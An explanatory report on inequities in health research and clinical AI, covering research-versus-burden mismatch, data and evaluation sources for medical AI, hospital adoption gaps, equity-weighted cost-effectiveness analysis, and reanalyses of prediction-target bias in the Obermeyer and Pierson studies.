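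Schmallenbach and colleagues tracked the mismatch over time with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of shares differs from another. For shares *p* and *q*, it is the sum over all diseases of *p* × log(*p*/*q*). It is zero when every disease's share of papers equals its share of burden. If two diseases each cause half the burden but the papers split 80 to 20, the divergence is about 0.2 with natural logarithms.

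The divergence fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. To find out why, the researchers recalculated it under two hypothetical scenarios. When each disease kept its 1999 share of papers but the burden changed as it actually did, the divergence fell almost exactly as observed. When the burden stayed as it was in 1999 but research changed, the divergence did not fall at all. A falling burden can shrink the mismatch without any change in research. If a disease causes 10% of the burden and gets 3% of the papers, a drop to 5% of the burden narrows the gap from seven percentage points to two.

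Most of the improvement came from a fall in the burden of communicable, maternal and nutritional conditions. These conditions reduced the 1999 divergence by about 75%, while noncommunicable diseases, chiefly cardiovascular disease, added back about 25%. The result means that scientists did not redirect their work as needs changed, although past research, on vaccines for example, may have helped reduce the burden. A delay in responding does not explain this, since research was no closer to the burden of ten years earlier.

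Basic and clinical research were alike in this respect, as were papers with and without acknowledged funding. But late-stage drug trials with industry involvement matched the burden of disease less closely than other research, and the gap closed more slowly. A plausible reason is that companies need customers who can pay, although Schmallenbach and colleagues did not test this.

COVID-19 showed that scientists can change research topics quickly. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes COVID-19, rose from 3% of papers in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years, while their share of the disease burden rose from 8% to 16%. In 2019, before COVID-19 began to kill large numbers of people in rich countries, the category's share of papers was less than half its share of the burden.

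Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region that raised its relative research effort on respiratory infections and tuberculosis, gut infections, maternal and neonatal disorders, and nutritional deficiencies. Together, these conditions made up more than half of the region's disease burden in 2019. This supports the idea that researchers who live near a problem are more likely to study it. Central and Southern Asia is a counterexample, because the burden of cardiovascular disease rose more there than in any other region and research on it did not keep up.

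African authorship also does not guarantee African control. US public funding supported more than 20% of the papers led by researchers in sub-Saharan Africa in several disease categories, and 41% of those on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. About 74% of research funding in Kenya comes from abroad, according to Omelo's article *Inside the fight to reclaim Africa's data and knowledge* in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

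Schmallenbach and colleagues projected that, if past trends continue, the divergence will rise from 0.18 in 2021 to 0.27 in 2050, because there is less communicable disease left to eliminate. They also estimated that if the United States stopped funding research led from other countries, the divergence would be 0.25 after five years instead of 0.20. Twenty years without the funding would undo almost half of the improvement of the previous two decades.

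The simulation removes every foreign-led paper that acknowledged American public funding and assumes that no one else will fund the work. This is pessimistic, because China, Britain, Canada and Australia already fund research on the diseases most exposed to the loss of American money. The simulation also assumes that disease burden will continue its past trend, which is optimistic because the United States has cut treatment programmes as well as research.

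### Where clinical AI gets its data

*Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022), a review of papers from 2019, is the most cited count for machine learning. The team trained a model to identify original clinical AI research, and it selected 7,314 papers from 30,576 search results. The United States supplied 40.8% of the databases, China 13.7%, Britain 6.7% and Germany 5.7%.

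These percentages come from two random samples of 300 papers each, drawn from the 7,314. Reviewers could identify the country in 505 cases. The American share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference, so the reviewers probably applied different rules. "Between a third and a half" is a safer summary of the American share than 40.8%.

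The shortage of data from poor countries is clearer. Of the 505 papers, five used databases from India, one from Zambia and one from South Africa. No other African country appears in the list.

Rana, Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, cite the review as evidence that ten high-income countries supplied 71% of the datasets. But China, the second-largest source, is an upper-middle-income country. Chinese institutions also employed more of the authors (24.0%) than American ones (18.4%). The data come from countries with big hospitals, digital records and many engineers, all of which China now has.

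Celi and colleagues also recorded medical specialties. Of 540 labels, 40.4% were for radiology, followed by pathology, neurology and ophthalmology. Obstetrics and gynaecology received four labels and infectious diseases two. Scans already exist as digital files in a standard format, often with a specialist's report attached, and they suit the image-recognition methods that were popular in 2019. Most first authors (59.6%) were data specialists rather than clinicians, and someone who starts with a method and looks for a dataset is likely to choose radiology. This pattern is probably the best evidence that researchers choose problems based on available data as well as medical need.

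Public datasets have the same gaps. Rana and colleagues report that a review of 110 MRI datasets found none from a low- or middle-income country. They also report that only 3.6% of the files for AI devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration disclose patients' race or ethnicity, so outsiders usually cannot find out whose data a company used.

### Which patients appear in evaluations

Doctors may use a model in a different country from the one its data come from. Two newer reviews looked at tests on patients. One, *Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective* (Yang, Nair and colleagues, 2024), found 159 studies published before January 2024 in which AI influenced people's care. High-income countries hosted 74.0% of them and upper-middle-income countries 23.7%. One study, in Mozambique, was in a low-income country.

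Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, restricted their count to systems with regulatory approval or in active clinical use. They found 510 qualifying papers published up to January 2024, but excluded 339 that lacked details of the patients or the performance. The remaining 171 evaluations covered 209,772 patients. Among the 164 with usable information on location, 28.7% took place in China and 18.9% in the United States. High-income countries had 62.2% of these patient cohorts, upper-middle-income countries 32.9%, lower-middle-income countries (a group that includes India and Nigeria) 4.9%, and low-income countries none. Within China and the United States, most of the patients came from affluent regions or cities.

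Chen, Li and Lin also compared the models with clinicians who judged the same cases. The models were correct 81.7% of the time and the clinicians 77.8%. The advantage disappeared in tests outside the city or country where a model was developed, with 74.1% for the models and 76.3% for the clinicians. In lower-middle-income countries the models scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%.

Chen, Li and Lin describe the last result as parity because the difference was not statistically significant, and suggest that such models could still help where specialists are scarce. But 4.9% of 164 is only eight evaluations, so a true deficit of five or six points could easily fail to reach significance. On these figures, the models could match local clinicians or be clearly worse. The breakdown by race is also weak, because the reviewers inferred patients' race from the country when a paper did not report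 it.

Both reviews count published research in English-language journals. A hospital can use a model for years without publishing on it, and staff at poor hospitals are less likely to have time to write papers. The searches also ended before most clinics had tried language models. The figures therefore show where researchers have tested AI, and only roughly where patients receive it. Where testing happens still matters for safety. A health ministry in a low-income country that looked for evidence of how well an approved model works on people like its own citizens would have found almost none.

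There is much less data on who pays for this work. Yang and colleagues recorded whether each study had funding, and found that 83.8% of those in high-income countries did, compared with 68.3% in upper-middle-income countries. They did not break the figures down by funder, which is what someone interested in power would most want to know. A study paid for by a ministry of health and one paid for by the company selling the product would both count as funded.

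### Rich and poor hospitals in the United States

National averages don't show how AI use differs between hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey that covered 2,203 American hospitals. They found that 69% used predictive AI, which estimates risks such as sepsis, and 77% used generative AI, most often to draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. They also estimated how much each hospital characteristic changed the chance of adoption, with the others held constant.

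| Hospital characteristic | Predictive AI (percentage points) | Generative AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a multi-hospital system | +24.4 | +16.3 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +12.9 | +10.6 |
| Critical access hospital | −8.2 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Area among the most deprived fifth | −6.0 | −5.5 |

A critical access hospital is a small hospital, usually rural and far from the next one. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the divide may be narrowing, because these hospitals lag in predictive AI but not detectably in generative AI. The confidence interval for generative AI runs from 7.9 points behind to 1.6 points ahead, so the gap could still be nearly as large as the one in predictive AI.

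*AI Adoption in US Cancer Centers* summarises earlier studies in which hospitals serving the most deprived neighbourhoods were significantly less likely to adopt AI. Those hospitals may also lack the technology that AI depends on. *Adoption of Health Information Technologies by Area Socioeconomic Deprivation Among US Hospitals* (Yan, Apathy and Chen, 2025) used data from 2018 to 2023 and found that hospitals in the most deprived areas were less likely to offer telehealth or to be able to query patient data electronically.

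The differences in 2024 were similar. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 53.9% of major teaching hospitals had generative AI built into their record systems, compared with 25.9% of non-teaching hospitals. Among the fifth of hospitals with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, the figure was 24.4%, compared with 33.3% elsewhere. Nationally, the share of hospitals with built-in generative AI rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

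Whether a late adopter's patients lose anything depends on what the tool does. A hospital without automatic billing codes may lose revenue, but this does not obviously harm its patients' health. Who makes the models matters more for which problems get attention. Among hospitals with predictive AI, members of multi-hospital systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use some models they had developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think that "self-developed" often means adapting a commercial product, but even adaptation gives a hospital some influence over what the model is for. Independent hospitals more often have to accept the problems that a software company has chosen.

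Poorer hospitals also do less testing. In a 2023 survey reported by MedTech Dive, a trade publication, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that 44% tested for bias and that well-resourced health systems tested more often than rural hospitals, critical access hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas. Everson and colleagues found that by 2024 about 66% tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy and 53% for bias.

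Among hospitals that used predictive models but did not routinely carry out any of three kinds of local evaluation, 28% already had generative AI. Patients at a poorly resourced hospital can therefore miss out on a useful model or be subject to one that nobody has checked on people like them, and the second outcome would look like progress in a count of adopters.

### Disease burden as a yardstick

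Research attention should not always be proportional to disease burden, although the comparisons of the two assume that it should. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* covers 64,671 papers on five eye conditions. Cataract and refractive disorders, such as short sight, caused 90.1% of the DALYs and accounted for 53.0% of publications, while glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration caused 9.0% and accounted for 45.8%.

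This gap may not be neglect, because glasses correct most refractive disorders and a short operation replaces a clouded lens. Most people who are still losing sight to these conditions need an optician or a surgeon more than a discovery. Doctors cannot restore the sight that glaucoma destroys, so researchers have more left to learn about it. Moving laboratory money from glaucoma to cataract until the shares matched might help no one. Research on how to deliver glasses and surgery cheaply could help millions, but a count by disease does not separate it from research on new lens materials.

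Iwasaki and colleagues also argue that developers have built AI for endoscopy largely around conditions that dominate practice in rich countries, such as colorectal cancer, and less around the stomach and oesophageal cancers that are a greater burden elsewhere. But a model for a different disease would not necessarily help, because a better diagnosis does not help a patient if no one can perform the procedure they need. In a survey of four eastern African countries, 63 of the 87 physicians who responded performed endoscopy, but only six performed the procedure that clears a blocked bile duct. Iwasaki and colleagues want local clinicians, patients and policymakers to identify the shortage first, and suggest that AI that helps to train operators might then be more useful than AI that reads images.

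The burden of a disease is how much health people lose to it, which doesn't show how much health more money would save. Suppose one disease causes 10 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year and another causes 1 million. If a given sum would avert 1% of the first burden or 30% of the second, it would save 100,000 healthy years if spent on the first disease and 300,000 if spent on the second.

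DALYs also involve value choices beyond the severity weights. A DALY counts the same whoever loses it, so anyone who thinks the worst-off should come first has to add a weight for that. Critics have also objected to comparing each death with a hypothetical longer life. Schmallenbach and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated their analysis with deaths alone and with the number of people affected, so their main finding does not depend on using DALYs.

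Burden estimates also depend on earlier research, so a neglected disease can appear to have a small burden because few people have studied it. Estimates of how many women have endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere, range from 1% to 10%, according to Chen, Pierson and colleagues. Burden estimates come mainly from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, so a well-resourced institution produces the figures used to judge other well-resourced institutions.

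These objections weaken any claim that a particular disease deserves a particular share of research. They are less of a problem for the finding that shares hardly changed between 1999 and 2019, while the disease burden shifted from infections to chronic disease. Differences in scientific promise might justify a mismatch in any one year, but they are unlikely to justify nearly the same division of effort in both 1999 and 2019.

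### Why HIV receives a third of health aid

Foreign aid is a useful test of the critique because it moves money from mostly rich donors to recipients who are not rich. In *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 3.7 million development projects from 2000 to 2022. About 320,000 of these projects concerned one of 17 disease categories and received $332 billion in total.

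| Disease category | Share of global burden | Share of health aid |
|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | 6% | 34% |
| Malaria and neglected tropical diseases | 5% | 12% |
| Nutritional deficiencies | 3% | 12% |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 17% | under 1% |
| Cancers | 10% | under 1% |
| Mental disorders | 6% | under 1% |
| All noncommunicable diseases | 59.5% | 2.5% |

At first sight, the HIV figure counts against the critique. HIV does the most damage in southern Africa, and donor governments would not have spent $112.4 billion on it and related infections if they paid only for their own citizens' diseases. The money also went roughly where the illness was, with a rank correlation across countries of 0.71 between HIV aid per person and HIV burden (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

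Some of the mismatch comes from the comparison itself. The burden shares are for the whole world, including rich countries that receive no aid and have a lot of heart disease and cancer. The data also leave out spending by recipient governments and households. People who take HIV drugs lose few healthy years, so successful aid lowers the burden and makes the aid look excessive. But the treatment works only as long as someone pays for it, so if donors cut the aid to match the remaining 6%, the burden would rise again. Stürenburg and colleagues treat the mismatch as a description, not as proof that donors misallocated aid.

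A defender of the critique can accept all this and still ask who decided that HIV should come first. Southern African countries rank high for HIV aid, but they rank lower than their disease burden would suggest for aid against gut infections, respiratory infections, nutritional deficiencies and the disorders of mothers and newborns. Stürenburg and colleagues attribute this to donors' historical priorities. Donors tend to like programmes that target one disease and show results quickly, as HIV drugs do. Better staffing on a maternity ward may not meet those criteria. In 2007 donors and the World Health Organization agreed to give more priority to health systems, but the older pattern has largely persisted.

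The correlation of 0.71 shows that the HIV money mostly went to the countries with the most HIV. It doesn't resolve this objection, because it doesn't show whether those countries would have put a third of the total into HIV if they had been able to choose.

In the figures that Chen, Pierson and colleagues cite, HIV, malaria and tuberculosis each received a share of global health research and development spending that was no more than a fifth of its share of the disease burden. HIV therefore looks underfunded in research, even though it looks overfunded in aid. Both can be true, since aid mostly pays to deliver existing interventions, so no single ratio of money to burden can show whether rich countries neglect a disease.

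The aid figures refute the claim that rich donors ignore the diseases of the poor, but they do not show whether donors let the poor choose which diseases to fund. Answering that would require comparing what recipient governments and patients asked for with what they got, and payment records do not include requests. The recent American cuts do show how much depended on the donor. Schmallenbach and colleagues cite a projection that the cuts to the US Agency for International Development could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. Even if donors had chosen the right disease, patients had no way to make them keep funding it.

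## Changing the problem and the prediction target: a calculation and two reanalyses

A funder that wants a model to help underserved patients needs to choose the right disease and the right target, the quantity the model will learn to predict. A bad target can undo a good choice of disease. For example, a hospital might pick diabetes because its poorest patients suffer most from it, then train a model to find the diabetics whose care will cost the most next year. Many of those could be richer patients who see more specialists.

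Economists have a method for comparing projects by who gains from them, which can guide the choice of disease. Two studies of American patients provide direct evidence on the choice of prediction target. In both, researchers trained new models on existing records to predict a different target and calculated who would have gained.

### Giving some people's health more weight

Health economists usually compare projects with *cost-effectiveness analysis*, which estimates how much health each project would produce for the money. In the standard version, a year of healthy life counts the same whoever gains it. With an *equity weight* of 2 for the poorest patients, one healthy year for them counts as much as two for anyone else.

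Weights matter only when the project that produces the most health is not the one that does most for the worst-off. Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2017), in *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns*, explain why the two can differ. Care costs more to deliver in remote areas with few good clinics, and programmes that depend on people changing their behaviour, for example by coming to a screening appointment, often work better in richer communities. In other cases there is no trade-off, because vaccination programmes can both raise total health and reduce inequality, while expensive hospital treatments in poorer countries may do neither.

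*Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis* is a way of handling the conflicts. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, divide it into two stages. Analysts first model how much health each option would give to each social group. They then judge the results against two aims, more total health and less unfair inequality. Their example is bowel cancer screening in England, where the health service could send extra reminders to everyone or only to selected groups. According to the first-stage model, targeted reminders would produce a smaller gain in total health but a larger reduction in inequality. Choosing between the two kinds of reminder takes a judgement about how much equality is worth, which the second stage expresses as a number.

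The first stage has to include losses as well as gains. Money for a new programme often comes from elsewhere in the health budget, so the patients there lose something. Cookson and colleagues point out that a programme can seem to favour the poor but turn out neutral, or even bad for them, if the money comes from services that poor people use more. This could happen if a district paid for a diagnostic model for rural clinics by cutting its community nurses.

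Some analysts avoid weights by imposing a fairness rule and calculating what must be given up to follow it. Such a rule can backfire, as in research on HIV treatment in South Africa described by Cookson and colleagues. The research tested a rule of treating either every eligible patient or none, to avoid a two-tier service. With a budget of $6 billion to $8 billion, the rule led to treating nobody, although treating some patients would have produced more health.

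### An invented example

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two models. The numbers here are invented and are the DALYs (lost years of healthy life) that each model would avert.

| | Better-off half | Worse-off half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Project B | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Without weights, A wins by 200 DALYs. Now let each DALY averted in the worse-off half count *w* times. Project A is then worth 900 + 100*w*, and project B is worth 80 + 720*w*. B wins when

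80 + 720*w* > 900 + 100*w*

620*w* > 820

*w* > 1.32 (approximately)

So B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a healthy year matters about a third more when it goes to someone in the worse-off half. Many people who care about inequality at all would accept that weighting.

The result changes if B might never reach patients. Suppose that A is certain to be deployed, because it runs in hospitals that already have computers and technicians, and that B has only an even chance. The expected value of B halves, and *w* must now exceed about 3.31. More generally, if B has a probability *p* of being deployed, it wins when

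*w* > (900 − 80*p*) / (720*p* − 100)

At a probability of 25%, the weight has to exceed 11. Below about 14%, no weight is large enough, because B's expected benefit to the worse-off half is smaller than A's.

But the funder can partly control this probability. If the foundation also paid for electricity, training and repairs, and this raised B's chance of deployment from 50% to 90%, the threshold would fall from 3.31 to about 1.51. If the extra money came from care that would have averted another 100 DALYs, split equally between the two halves, the threshold would still fall, to about 1.76. An analyst who treated B's low chance of deployment as fixed would be rating B lower because its clinics are poor.

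### Who sets the weight

The formula ranks the two projects once someone has chosen *w*, but it doesn't determine who should choose it. The argument about power is about that choice, which economists, committees and governments have made in very different ways.

A common method derives the weight from how unequal people's health already is. It uses a formula that goes back to the economist Anthony Atkinson:

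*w* = (lifetime health of the better-off group / lifetime health of the worse-off group)^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) is the *inequality aversion parameter*. At zero, everyone's health counts equally, and higher values give more priority to the worse-off group. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Skarda, Lomas and Cookson, 2026) applies this formula to England. It measures lifetime health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in worse health as less. People born in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods can expect 66.4 QALYs, compared with 77.6 for those born in the least deprived fifth. A health gain in the most deprived fifth counts 1.17 times as much as one in the least deprived fifth when ε is 1, and 4.79 times as much when ε is 10.

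These figures can be applied to the invented example. If the middle fifth of neighbourhoods is split between the two halves of the population, the worse-off half can expect about 69.3 QALYs and the better-off half about 75.9. If both projects are certain to be deployed, B ranks higher when ε is above roughly 3.1. If B has only an even chance of being deployed, ε has to be above 13.

How health is measured can matter as much as the choice of ε, although it looks like a technical matter and the choice of ε is openly a value judgement. Many countries do not collect the detailed surveys that QALYs require, so analysts there may have to count years without a disability, or years in which people rate their own health as good. Both measures give any other year a value of zero, as if the person were dead, which makes the gap between rich and poor look wider. The last column below applies Skarda and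 colleagues' estimates to the two halves of the population, with ε held at 10.

| Measure of lifetime health | Most deprived fifth (years) | Least deprived fifth (years) | Weight on worse-off half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted years | 66.4 | 77.6 | 2.5 |
| Years without limiting illness or disability | 53.4 | 69.4 | 4.4 |
| Years in good health | 51.4 | 70.0 | 5.3 |

If B has a 50% chance of deployment, the foundation should choose A on the first measure and B on the other two. The choice of project depends on which survey question the analyst had available, even when the country, the patients and the stated concern for equality are the same. Skarda and colleagues propose a correction that gives each year with a disability its average quality score, with a further deduction because disabled people in deprived areas tend to be in worse health than disabled people elsewhere.

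One way to choose ε is to ask the public. In an online survey of 244 people in England, the median answer implied an ε of 10.95. A survey of 165 people in Uganda implied that a health gain for the poorest fifth should count about six times as much as one for the richest, and an Australian survey implied five times. The results were similar across three quite different countries, but the samples are small, and people's answers to hypothetical questions may not hold in a real decision in which their own hospital loses money.

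American researchers tend to use much lower values. According to *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment*, the United States has no established figure, and earlier literature suggests a range from 0.5 to 3.0. In *Medicaid Expansion Among Nonelderly Adults and Cardiovascular Disease*, a study of public insurance for people with low incomes, the researchers used 0.5, which they call "conservative", for their main results and tested other values as a check. With England's health gap, 0.5 would give the worse-off half a weight of only 1.05. The foundation would choose A at every value in the American range, though only narrowly at 3.0. It would choose B at the value the English public gave.

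Cookson and colleagues think decision-makers, rather than analysts, should set the weight in consultation with the people affected. They recommend that analysts show the results under several weights. This makes the value judgement explicit, but the decision stays with the people who already had it, and they may ignore those they consult.

One such decision-maker in England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises the public health service on which treatments to pay for. In May 2025 it published rules for the distributional analyses that drug companies may submit. NICE's *Support document* on health inequalities lets companies show how a drug's benefits are spread across five levels of deprivation, but it rules out weights, so a QALY must count the same whoever gains it. A committee can then decide that the effect on inequality is large enough to justify paying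 a higher price than usual, which in effect applies a weight without the committee having to state it.

According to NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its board, committees had already considered such analyses before the rules appeared, in appraisals of a treatment for the inherited blood disorders sickle cell disease and beta-thalassaemia. Between May 2025 and July 2026, companies submitted them in two more published appraisals. In one, for a cervical cancer treatment, the committee accepted that the treatment could reduce inequality and that this could affect the acceptable price, despite weaknesses in the analysis. In the other, for bile duct cancer, the committee expected a negligible effect. NICE regards the low number as normal because it intended the method for exceptional cases. There is a reasonable case for its caution,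 since a fixed weight taken from a small survey could push committees into bad decisions. Even so, people surveyed in England wanted a large explicit weight, and NICE, which acts on their behalf, has decided not to use one.

The United States government adopted weights and then dropped them. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, issued guidance with a formula for weighting a rule's costs and benefits by the income of the people affected. If ε is 1, a dollar to a group with half the national median income counts as two dollars. The weights applied to money, but agencies could have used them for health regulations. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a former Food and Drug Administration analyst describes taking part in the first weighted analysis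 published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which appeared in 2024.

*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that the guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until the budget office rescinded it in February 2025. That April, the office's director revoked a companion document that contained the same formula, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). The public could comment on the 2023 draft, and voters had chosen both administrations, but poor Americans had no more direct control over the number meant to represent their interests, which lasted less than two years.

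Suppose instead that the foundation let a panel of patients from the worse-off half set *w*. The panel could get project B by choosing any number above 1.32, but it could not change the list of projects. If the patients wanted a model for something else, or wanted nurses and no model, no value of *w* would get it for them. Equity weights can therefore correct a ranking that favours the better-off, but patients who control the weights still depend on someone else to propose a project worth choosing.

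### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. Large health systems run "care management" programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million Americans a year.

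In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product. Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and to data on the patients' later health. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

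The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs in the following year. It was fair when judged by that target, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, a property statisticians call *calibration*. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

At equal scores, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients also had worse-controlled diabetes, higher blood pressure, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. These measurements reflect the state of the body more directly than a count of diagnoses, which depends partly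 on how often someone sees a doctor.

The explanation is that patients do not always get the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had less surgery in hospital and fewer visits to specialists, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some patients could not easily reach a clinic or take time off work, and that others trusted doctors less or received worse treatment from them. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

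The team then tested the effect of the prediction target directly by training three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only what each model predicted. They tested the models on the third of the data they had held back from training, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured |
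|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. The model then found fewer of the most expensive patients, which might matter to a hospital that runs the programme to save money. But such a hospital would probably do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs, since nurses can prevent an emergency admission more easily than a planned operation. Predicting avoidable costs also raised the share of Black patients by half, so in this case the interests of the institution and the patients overlapped more than the original design allowed for.

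The same study is more often cited for a larger figure, that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers started with the patients the real algorithm had selected and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual health in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which would not be available when a real prediction is made. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

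Doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the study's own test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%, so changing the prediction target would have raised the share of Black patients more than the doctors' review did.

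After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the company and the researchers tried a new prediction target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They began an unpaid collaboration to build the change into a later version of the product.

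This is strong evidence that the target matters, because the researchers changed nothing else and the result held up in national data. It is weaker evidence about what would help patients, because the researchers had to assume, as hospitals do, that the sickest patients gain most from care management. An extra appointment may not help some very sick patients, while someone with two conditions and no transport might gain a great deal. Testing the assumption would require randomly assigning patients to the programme and comparing the benefit at different levels of illness. The study also does not cover people without insurance, who generate no claims and so never receive a score.

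This case gives some support to both sides of the argument about power. The industry chose cost as the target, which suited the organisations that pay the bills. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Patients had no part in this, and few are likely to have known that a score existed. On the other hand, Obermeyer and colleagues think that predicting cost was a reasonable choice that went wrong inadvertently, and the manufacturer cooperated once it saw the results. A well-meaning company with better information might have avoided the problem without giving up any control. But the company lacked a reason to look for the problem, which people whom the software passed over would have had.

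### Predicting patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

The second study examined why Black patients with knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint wears down, report much more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or the knees may really be worse in ways that radiologists' standard grading does not capture. The first explanation suggests treatment with psychological and social support, and the second suggests physiotherapy, medicine or surgery.

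In a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, Emma Pierson and four colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. Pierson also co-wrote Chen and colleagues' review of ethical machine learning, and two of the others, Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, had studied the cost algorithm. The team used X-rays from 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The X-rays came from a publicly funded research project that followed participants for four years and regularly asked them how much their knees hurt. Counting each knee separately at each visit gave 36,369 observations.

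Radiologists usually describe such X-rays with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. Its inventors developed it in the 1950s in white British populations. A model trained in the ordinary way would learn to reproduce these grades, along with anything they leave out. Pierson and colleagues trained theirs to predict the patient's own pain score instead. The score runs from 0 to 100, and lower numbers mean more pain. The model adjusted itself to minimise this loss function:

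(reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × the sum of (recorded feature − predicted feature)²

The recorded features were the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 others that radiologists had noted, such as bony growths, and λ set how much they counted. Radiologists' knowledge therefore still helped train the model, but the main target came from patients. The model used only the X-ray to make predictions.

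The researchers tested the model on 1,295 people who were not in the training data. Black patients, who made up 16% of this group, scored 10.6 points worse for pain than everyone else. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same model score, so the grade explained only 9% of the gap, while the model explained 43%. The model also explained more of the gap than the grade did for two other underserved groups.

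| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

Pierson and colleagues checked whether the model had simply learned to recognise Black patients from their X-rays and predict more pain for them, which would shrink the gap without revealing anything about knees. They found that the model also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial and income group. It had therefore learned more than race, although the check doesn't rule out that race contributed.

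Another experiment, designed to test the value of diverse training data, also bears on this worry. The team retrained the model without X-rays from Black patients and compared it with five models trained on sets of the same size that included Black patients but left out some of the others. The model trained without Black patients still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. The five models trained on diverse data explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade.

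A model trained without Black patients cannot learn that they report more pain, so the figure of 2.3 is good evidence that X-rays contain signs of pain that the standard grade misses. The researchers conclude that the rise from 2.3 to 4.9 came from features that are more common or more painful in Black patients' knees, which is probably right. The new target and the diverse data each contributed a substantial part of the result.

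Among patients who began with equal pain, those with worse model scores were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits. This would be hard to explain if the model had picked up only artifacts of how the images were taken.

The model accounted for just 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade, so it explains a difference between groups much better than why a particular person hurts. Nobody knows which features of the image it relied on. All the patients came from one research project, and the researchers wanted tests in other populations. Finding the pain in the knee also does not rule out a social cause. Thirty years of lifting boxes can damage a joint, and that damage will show up on an X-ray.

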